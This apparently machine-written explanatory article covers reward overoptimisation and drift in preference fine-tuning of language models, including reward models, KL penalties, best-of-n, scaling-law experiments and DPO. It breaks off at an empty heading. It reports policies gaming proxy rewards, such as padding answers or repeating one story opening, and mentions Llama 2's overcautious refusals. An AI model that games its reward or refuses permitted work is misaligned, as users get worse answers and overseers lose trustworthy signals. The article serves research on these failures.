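# Drift from the true objective in preference fine-tuning of language models

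## How preference fine-tuning works and how drift is measured

A language model fresh from pretraining can only continue text. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then ran on into an executive order, a gambling law and some remarks about the calendar. Developers train such a model further to turn it into an assistant. Preference fine-tuning is the part of that training based on judgements of which of two answers is better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT.

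Developers use preference fine-tuning because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many such choices, fit a second model that predicts them, and train the language model to give answers that this second model scores highly. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true objective, which is what the developers want but can measure only in part. The two tend to rise together at first. Drift is the part of the gain in proxy reward that the true objective does not share, and overoptimisation is the stage at which further gains in proxy reward make the model worse on the true objective.

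### From ranked answers to a score

Developers first train the pretrained model on examples of questions with good answers, until it reliably answers instead of rambling. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose recipe many later models adapted, used roughly 10,000 examples for this step, according to Lambert. In reinforcement learning, the resulting model is called a policy. For every prompt x, it gives each possible answer y a probability, π(y|x). The policy at this point, before preference fine-tuning, is the reference policy, π_ref.

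The next step is to collect people's comparisons of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book of the same title), gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, since Zuma had left office in 2018, but was also about thirty words longer and more guarded. The label records only which answer won, so a model fitted to such labels has to estimate from thousands of other pairs how much accuracy contributed to the win and how much length or manner did.

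The usual way of fitting that model goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose each answer has a hidden score r(x, y). The chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A beats B | x) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%.

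The reward model is a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score. Developers adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, with winner y_w and loser y_l, they minimise the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is about 0.05 if the reward model scores the winner three points above the loser, and about 3.05 if it scores the winner three points below. The larger loss produces a larger correction to the model's weights.

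Two properties of this fit matter for drift. First, it uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. Second, as Liu and colleagues point out, if the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features, the fit is a logistic regression on the feature differences between winning and losing answers. Any feature that winners have more of, and that the other features do not account for, therefore gets a positive weight. Length is an obvious candidate, and the regression cannot distinguish between people liking length itself and people liking answers that happened to be long.

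### From a score to a new policy

In the last step the developers sample answers from the policy, score them with the reward model, and shift the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. They do not let it chase the score freely, because the reward model has seen only answers of the ordinary kind and its scores elsewhere are guesswork. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

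maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a given prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

summed over all possible answers. In words: draw answers from the new policy, ask how many times likelier each has become than it was under the reference policy, and average the logarithms. The unit is the nat. Practitioners call this the KL distance, although, as Lambert notes, it is not a true distance (swapping the two policies changes the result). They estimate it in just the way the formula suggests, by sampling answers and comparing log-probabilities.

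This objective has an exact solution. Divide it by β, move the reward inside the logarithm, and what remains, apart from a constant, is minus the KL distance between π and the policy

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL distance is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best the policy can do is to match π_opt. Preference fine-tuning, in other words, aims at the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Real training only approaches this target, usually with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same target without a separate reward model.

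The solution also explains why small errors in a reward model can matter. The ratio of two answers' probabilities changes by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. If β is 0.1, scoring an answer one point too high makes it about 22,000 times more likely, relative to any other answer, than it would be with the correct score. An answer that the reference policy gives very rarely can therefore end up with most of the probability, though an answer it never gives stays at zero.

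### Best-of-n

Developers can also increase the proxy reward without any training. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers to a prompt, score each one with the proxy reward, and return the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers users receive, so that distribution also has a KL distance from the reference policy.

That distance has a neat formula. Rank every answer by its reward and let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower, so that u runs from 0 to 1. For an answer at rank u to win, the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it, which makes it n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

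KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The result is exact when no two answers tie, and an upper bound when some do. It gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64, and is still under 6 for n = 1,000. Because it doesn't depend on the prompt or the reward model, experimenters can use best-of-n to increase optimisation pressure by a known amount and observe the effect. Reinforcement learning typically needs a much larger KL distance to achieve its gains, and Lambert warns against treating KL distances from different methods as equivalent.

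### Goodhart's law

The expectation that a proxy will go wrong when it is optimized is older than language models. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. His observation is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to advance the goal it stands for. In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for favorable noise. In the extremal variant, the highest scores lie far from the ordinary cases in which the proxy and goal were correlated, and the correlation breaks down there. In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy directly (such as padding an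 answer because good answers tend to be long) doesn't advance the goal. In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims learns what the measure is and arranges to score well on it.

Research on language models focuses mostly on the extremal variant. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual course. Early in training, a high proxy reward corresponds to real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial marks of quality. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets better at earning reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward is a poor measure of quality for the answers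 the policy now gives.

### Three answers, worked through

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reference policy gives answers A and B with probability 0.49 each and answer C with probability 0.02. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so the rare answer is also the worst. The reward model's score is 60% true value and 40% some spurious quality, such as a confident tone, on which the answers rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The proxy rewards are therefore 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C.

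This reward model is good by the usual tests. Its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true value across answers drawn from the reference policy. When two drawn answers differ, it ranks the better one higher 92% of the time. Its only error is ranking C above the other two answers, and the reference policy rarely produces C.

Gans gives the expected true value at the start and as the penalty approaches zero. The rows between them follow from the reweighting formula.

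| Penalty strength β | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.918 | 0.009 | 0.073 | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
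| Towards zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

The true value rises before it falls. While the penalty is strong, fine-tuning mainly moves probability from B to A, which the reward model ranks correctly, so both the proxy reward and the true value rise. The true value peaks at about 0.862, near β = 0.035. By then B has almost vanished, and the policy can increase the proxy reward further only by moving probability from A to C, for a gain of 0.02 per answer. Below a β of about 0.008, the policy is worse than it was before any preference fine-tuning. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so it does not reveal the decline in true value.

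Best-of-n shows the same pattern. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one is a C, and a C is always selected over the others. The expected true value falls from 0.844 with four draws to 0.762 with sixteen and 0.537 with sixty-four.

Lambert calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, but Gans's mathematics shows it only under certain conditions. If the reward equals true value, reweighting can never lower the average, however weak the penalty. The collapse requires an answer like C, which the reward model overrates enough to rank first. A real model has so many possible answers that it would be surprising if none were like C, and to that extent Lambert's view seems right. But the example doesn't show how much optimisation pressure it takes before such answers matter in practice. That depends on how rare they are and how badly the reward model overrates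 them, which only experiments can settle.

### KL distance, drift, overoptimisation and harm

Discussions of the subject often run together four quantities that the table makes it possible to keep apart.

KL distance measures how much the distribution of answers has changed, not whether the answers have improved. Between the reference policy and β = 0.03, the policy moved 0.64 nats and improved, but over the next 0.28 nats it lost about two-thirds of that gain.

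Measuring drift means comparing the gain in proxy reward with the gain on a second measure. The second measure can be human judgments, an outside benchmark, a reward model fitted to held-back comparisons, or a stronger model whose score the experimenter treats as the truth (a gold reward). The experimenter plots both scores against KL distance or training time and looks for the point where they diverge. Because the scores rarely share a scale, the shapes of the curves are more informative than the size of the gap between them.

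Overoptimisation is a narrower term than drift. A policy has drifted if its proxy reward keeps rising while its true value stays flat. The extra training was wasted, but the policy is no worse. Overoptimisation begins only when the true value starts to fall.

Harm to a person depends on who reads an answer and what they do with it. In the table, C's share rises from 2% to 7% by β = 0.03, where the average true value is close to its best. That would hardly matter if C were only dull, but if it were dangerous medical advice, users would see it three and a half times as often from a model that looked much improved on average.

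The size of the KL distance does not show how harmful a change in the policy is. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in a thousand with "Certainly!" and the new policy opens every answer that way but otherwise answers as before. The KL distance is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 sampling produces, but the change only irritates readers. Now suppose the reference policy gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 10,000, and the new policy does so in one out of 100. Dangerous answers are a hundred times more common, but the KL distance is less than 0.04 nats.

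KL distance predicts how much a model forgets. In experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which Lambert describes, the further fine-tuning moved a model from its starting point, as measured on the new task, the more it forgot of its earlier tasks (R² of 0.96). But forgetting happens whether or not the reward is accurate, so it does not measure drift from the true objective. Similarly, the penalty on KL distance limits how far the policy moves in any direction, not just away from the true objective, and it fails under some conditions.

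Not every irritating habit of a fine-tuned model is drift. Early chat versions of Llama 2 became notorious for refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, on the grounds that it is wrong to harm living beings. Lambert thinks the guidelines behind the training data and the instructions given to the deployed model were more responsible than too much RLHF, which many people blamed. If a company asks for extreme caution and gets it, the proxy matched the company's objective, and the problem is the objective itself.

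### Where preference rewards are still used

Developers have relied less on preference reward models since 2024. For mathematics and programming, they now mostly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe such rewards as the standard and say they allow much longer optimisation than preference models do. Verifiable rewards are still proxies, however. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with an invented derivation.

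Developers still train on preferences for tasks where a program cannot check the output. Baldo and colleagues give clinical counselling and creative writing as examples. Lambert adds the general manner of an assistant, including the deliberate shaping of its personality, which companies call character training. Many recipes combine preferences with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, was trained on about a million preference pairs before a short stage of verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, did most of its reinforcement learning on checkable problems and finished with a stage that mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models. The leading American companies do not publish their full recipes, so it is uncertain how much weight preferences carry in their newest models.

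Much of the preference data in open recipes now comes from language models, because a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. Using model labels may therefore worsen drift, since noise tends to average out over many comparisons, whereas the reward model learns a consistent bias that optimisation can then exploit.

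The main alternative to preference models on open-ended tasks is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. Rubrics make the target explicit, but they cover only what someone thought to write down, so Baldo and colleagues still see a use for preference models. They cite a 2026 study in which even psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another when they rated language models' answers with a shared, calibrated rubric.

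## Measuring drift with a model in place of human judges

Researchers have to find out by experiment how far they can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse, and the first judges were people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a team at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, optimising several policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and at the highest levels they were anti-correlated with its scores.

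That curve covers only one reward model. Finding out how the peak moves with reward model size or the amount of data takes dozens of curves, and each point needs many labels because neighbouring policies differ only slightly. In *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for this kind of research, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to judge a single model on 805 instructions. At that price, judging twenty checkpoints for each of ten reward models would cost about $48,000.

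### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judges by treating one reward model's scores as the ground truth. This gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. A policy from the GPT-3 family wrote pairs of answers to a broad mix of instructions. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers held back for testing.

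They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the answers with the gold model. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty except in one set of runs. Other researchers have since used the same setup to test ensembles of reward models.

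Gao and colleagues made the reward models' scores comparable by shifting each model's scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and rescaling the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation better than the reference policy's average answer.

One example applies best-of-n to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. It still won at 1,000 draws. Scores on single questions are erratic, and on this one the gold score recovered with more draws, but averaged over many questions the gold score rises and then falls smoothly.

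### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL distance. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, which makes it a convenient scale. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are numbers fitted to the data, with separate values for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first and β how fast drift eats into the climb.

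For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. The peak therefore lies at a KL distance of α²/4β², and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the location of the peak, as the maximum score.) The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL distance is four times that at the peak. Beyond that point, the answers are worse than they would be without any optimisation.

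For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, that is, at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

Substituting this into the curve gives a peak height of βd, or β · e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at log d = α/β, where d is e times as large as at the peak and the KL distance is about 7.4 times as large. The gain therefore declines more slowly with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, relative to where each peaks.

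The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL distance of 7.4 nats. With β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.79, at 20 nats. Reducing β by one-fifth nearly triples the KL distance the policy can cover before its gold score starts to fall.

The slope of the reinforcement learning curve becomes infinite as d approaches zero, because log d goes to minus infinity. This cannot be right for a policy that has barely begun to train. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes this but predicts the curve much less accurately at large d.

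A formula with two adjustable parameters can fit many smooth, hump-shaped curves, so the good fit alone is weak evidence. The best-of-n formula's success in predicting new data is stronger evidence. The researchers chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve for reinforcement learning passed a weaker test, in which they fitted it to the early part of existing runs and checked it against the rest.

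### What moves the peak

Larger reward models are harder to overoptimise. For best-of-n, both α and β change smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size and let only β fall as the reward model grew. In their fit, the whole benefit of a larger reward model therefore comes from a lower β, to which the peak is very sensitive.

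More data also helps, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons barely improved the results. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. However, α and β did not change in a regular way with the amount of data, and the 2022 work gives no formula for the relationship.

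Policy size made less difference than one might expect, given that a more capable policy might find the reward model's weak spots sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The evidence is thin because only two sizes were tested.

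A later experiment suggests otherwise. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the verdicts of proxy judges. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy's around step 130. The two findings can both be true, because these peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL distance. But a developer who moves to a larger policy and keeps the old training schedule could train past the peak.

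Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A run with a strong penalty stopped moving early, at the same gold score an unpenalised run had at that distance, so the penalty acted like early stopping. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

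They warned that this could depend heavily on training settings, and it probably does. Lambert states the opposite as the general rule, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the penalty, using early stopping in every run. A 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 20.6% of the time before reinforcement learning, 21.7% after it without a penalty, and 27.6% after it with one. If the penalty were only another way of stopping early, it should have added little to runs that already stopped early.

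Because KL distance is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues also plotted the gold score against the proxy score. The two methods look very similar on this plot, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores and later reaches a higher peak gold score.

The fitted curve also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose developers split a run of total length d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each. Every round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Added up, the rounds gain

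d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than a single run. In the illustration with α = 1 and β = 0.5, splitting the run to the peak into two rounds would lift the gold score from 1.36 to 2.30. The sum assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances simply add, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

### Why noise alone cannot produce the fall

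Noise, the regressional form of Goodhart's law, can explain why the highest-scoring answers fall short of their scores, but not why answers get worse as optimization continues.

Let the true value of an answer be X and the proxy score be X + Z, where Z is noise that has nothing to do with X. Suppose both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The best guess at X, for an answer with proxy score s, is then a straight line in s:

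E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The slope is the covariance of X with X + Z, which is just Var(X), divided by the variance of X + Z. If value and noise vary equally, the slope is one half. Answers with a proxy score of 2 are worth 1 on average, and answers with a proxy score of 4 are worth 2. The shortfall grows from 1 to 2, but the answers keep getting better. However large the noise, the slope stays above zero. Gao and colleagues prove the same result, to a close approximation, for any noise confined to a narrow range. (Noise with rare but enormous errors falls outside the proof.)

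Yet the gold score fell, so the reward model's errors must have got worse in the region where optimisation was pushing the policy. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better among the comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and a policy can then write answers far longer than any in the comparisons without making them more useful. They suggest that the shortfall in α comes from noise and the β term from failures outside the training data.

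That reading is plausible, but the experiment does not distinguish between the two. The labels contained no noise, since the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. Only the proxy's own error could act as noise, and there is no reason to expect a neural network's errors to be independent of the answer it is scoring.

### How far a given amount of data can carry a policy

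Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied the missing formula for data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They asked how large a KL distance developers should allow, given the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They found that the best achievable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the average distance the policy may move.

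Their model is deliberately bare. There is a large stock of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer eligible with probability p, so p measures how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another. Somebody picks M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come. The base policy knows nothing about rewards and therefore earns μ on average. An informed policy can use the comparisons however it likes, within its KL budget. The theorem limits how far above μ it can get:

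gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof finds two separate ceilings, one from the KL budget and one from the data.

The KL ceiling rests on a standard inequality. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. (The two sides are equal when P is Q reweighted by e^f, which is the reweighting that preference fine-tuning aims at.) Let Q describe the base policy, let P describe the informed one, and set f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Because the base policy chooses blindly, its R behaves like an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes

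t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives a ceiling of K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every t, and the ceiling is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). It does not depend on the data, so it applies even to a policy with perfect knowledge of every reward.

The data ceiling depends on the number of different answers compared, which is at most 2M for M comparisons. The policy has learned nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. No policy can therefore do better than one that knows the exact reward of every compared answer and picks the best eligible one. Z is that policy's gain, counted as zero if there are no candidates or all of them are below μ.

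The largest term in a sum of positive terms is never more than the sum. So e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over all the compared, eligible answers. There are at most 2pM of these on average, and each contributes at most e^(t²σ²/2) on average, which puts the average of e^(tZ) at no more than (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, e raised to t times the average of Z is no greater than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

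average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t reduces it to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both upper bounds hold, so the smaller one is the limit.

The data ceiling rises slowly as comparisons are added. Let p = 1, the most generous case, in which every comparison is relevant to every prompt. With 3,000 comparisons, log(6,001) is 8.7 and the ceiling is about 4.2 standard deviations. With 300,000, log(600,001) is 13.3 and the ceiling is about 5.2, so a hundred times as many comparisons raises it by about one standard deviation. The same logarithms give the KL distance at which the two ceilings meet, 8.7 nats for the smaller dataset and 13.3 for the larger. Each doubling of the data adds about 0.7 nats to that distance.

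There may be no policy that reaches these ceilings. To establish a gain that is achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair in a small set of answers, which reveals the complete ranking. Three thousand comparisons are enough to rank 77 answers, and 300,000 are enough for 774. The best of 77 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 774 about 3.2. So with p = 1 and a generous KL budget, the best achievable gain from 3,000 comparisons is between 2.4 and 4.2. As both the data and the KL budget grow, the guaranteed gain and the ceiling come to within a factor of √2 of each other. Noisy labels lower the gain that this construction guarantees but do not change the form of the law.

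The theorem limits how far the true reward can rise, but it doesn't make the true reward fall. In the construction, an answer's proxy score is its expected true reward given the comparisons, so any policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward. There is therefore no drift, however strongly the policy is optimised against the proxy. An answer that nobody compared would get a score of μ in the construction, whereas a trained reward model gives it whatever score its weights happen to produce, which makes overoptimisation possible. So a KL budget well beyond log M is at best useless, and with a trained reward model it is probably harmful.

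### Testing the data law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 setup with newer models. The gold reward model was Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. A Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any n.

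They then fitted four simple formulas to those peaks, each with two free constants. In some runs they added noise to the labels by drawing each from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them. In others they replaced best-of-n with tilting, which reweights the sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy score. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that each formula explains in four of the ten settings.

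| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak clearly does not grow in proportion to the amount of data or to its square root. It is much harder to tell whether it grows as √log M or log M, because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range, √log M plotted against log M deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise. For the 0.6B proxy, the two fit equally well with exact labels, and log M fits very slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, statistical tests favour √log M.

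Returns diminish steeply under either formula, but the difference between them has some practical importance. Suppose a developer has gone from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and is considering 30 million. The extra data will add about 58% of what the first increase added if √log M is right, and about 74% if log M is right.

The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. Because the law's constants were free, the experiment tests the law's shape but not the height of the ceiling. However, the law fitted even though gold scores for individual prompts were lopsided, which suggests that the fit does not depend entirely on normality, the theory's most artificial assumption.

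A larger limitation of the 2026 study is that it trains no policy. Best-of-n and tilting both choose among answers that the reference policy has already written. A policy in training can gradually move towards answers that the reference policy would not produce in 8,192 attempts, where a reward model is least reliable. The study's curves may therefore make the proxies look more reliable than they would be in training.

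Experiments that do train policies show the decline. Raychev and colleagues report that gold ratings ended an average of 60 Elo points below their peak with judges that gave only a verdict, and 130 points below with judges that reasoned first. (In Elo, the chess rating system, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.) Other researchers have found the same rise and fall under DPO, which uses no separate reward model. In the runs by Raychev and colleagues, a judge's accuracy on fixed examples was also a poor guide to how good a policy it would train. A judge that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed 82.3% of the time.

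### The gold score is not a person

All these experiments measure how far one model's scores depart from another's. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out a second source of drift, the difference between the labels and what people actually want. In their riddle about the thing full of holes, the best of 30,000 answers defined a pothole as a weakness that lets water into a surface and damages vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

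In a worse case, from the creative-writing study, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of one policy's stories opened with the same line at the point where its gold rating peaked. Their gold model, fine-tuned on Reddit readers' votes, compares two stories at a time, so it cannot detect that nearly all of the policy's stories share an opening.

A gold model and its proxies may also share mistakes. If both overrate the same kind of answer, drift toward such answers will not show up in the gold score. In the 2022 study, both came from the GPT-3 family. The 2026 data study is less exposed to this problem because its gold model was built on Llama and its proxies on Qwen.

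The choice of judge can determine whether win rates peak and then decline. Dubois and colleagues ran the same training methods three times, each time using one source for both the training labels and the final verdicts. The sources were crowdworkers, a varied panel of simulated annotators with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random, and GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. Win rates rose and then fell with the crowdworkers and the noisy panel, but they never fell with GPT-4 alone, even though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators at least as often as the panel did. GPT-4 was much more consistent than people are, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistency in human labels weakens the reward model and causes part of the decline.

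Inconsistent labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the gold labels of 2022 were perfectly consistent and the scores still fell. Consistent labels may only move the peak beyond the range that the experiment covered. But relying on GPT-4's verdicts would have misled a developer about which method to use. By those verdicts, picking the best of 1,024 answers was much better than training with PPO. When people supplied both the labels and the verdicts, PPO won 55% of its comparisons with an older OpenAI model, and best-of-1,024 won 51%.

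## Drift without a separate reward model: DPO on summaries

In the experiments so far, the policy could exploit the errors of a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, has no such model and trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. But the win rates of DPO policies also rise and then fall, often before training has gone through the data once.

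### Writing the reward as a log-ratio

DPO starts from the exact solution of the usual objective, in which the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers in a comparison and so cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

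L = −log σ(m), with m = β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The policy also serves as the reward model, and its implicit reward is β times the log-ratio. Training lowers the loss by raising the odds of the winner over the loser above their value under the reference policy. To reach a margin m of 1, these odds must grow by a factor of e^(1/β), so a weaker penalty (smaller β) requires a larger change.

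Two related methods use the same margin as DPO but a different loss. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses (m − 1)², and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses max(0, 1 − m). The DPO loss never reaches zero, so widening the margin always reduces it, although by m = 5 its gradient with respect to m is about 1% of its starting value. The SLiC loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, while the IPO loss rises again if the margin goes above 1, which favours reducing the margin back to 1.

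### The measurement on Reddit summaries

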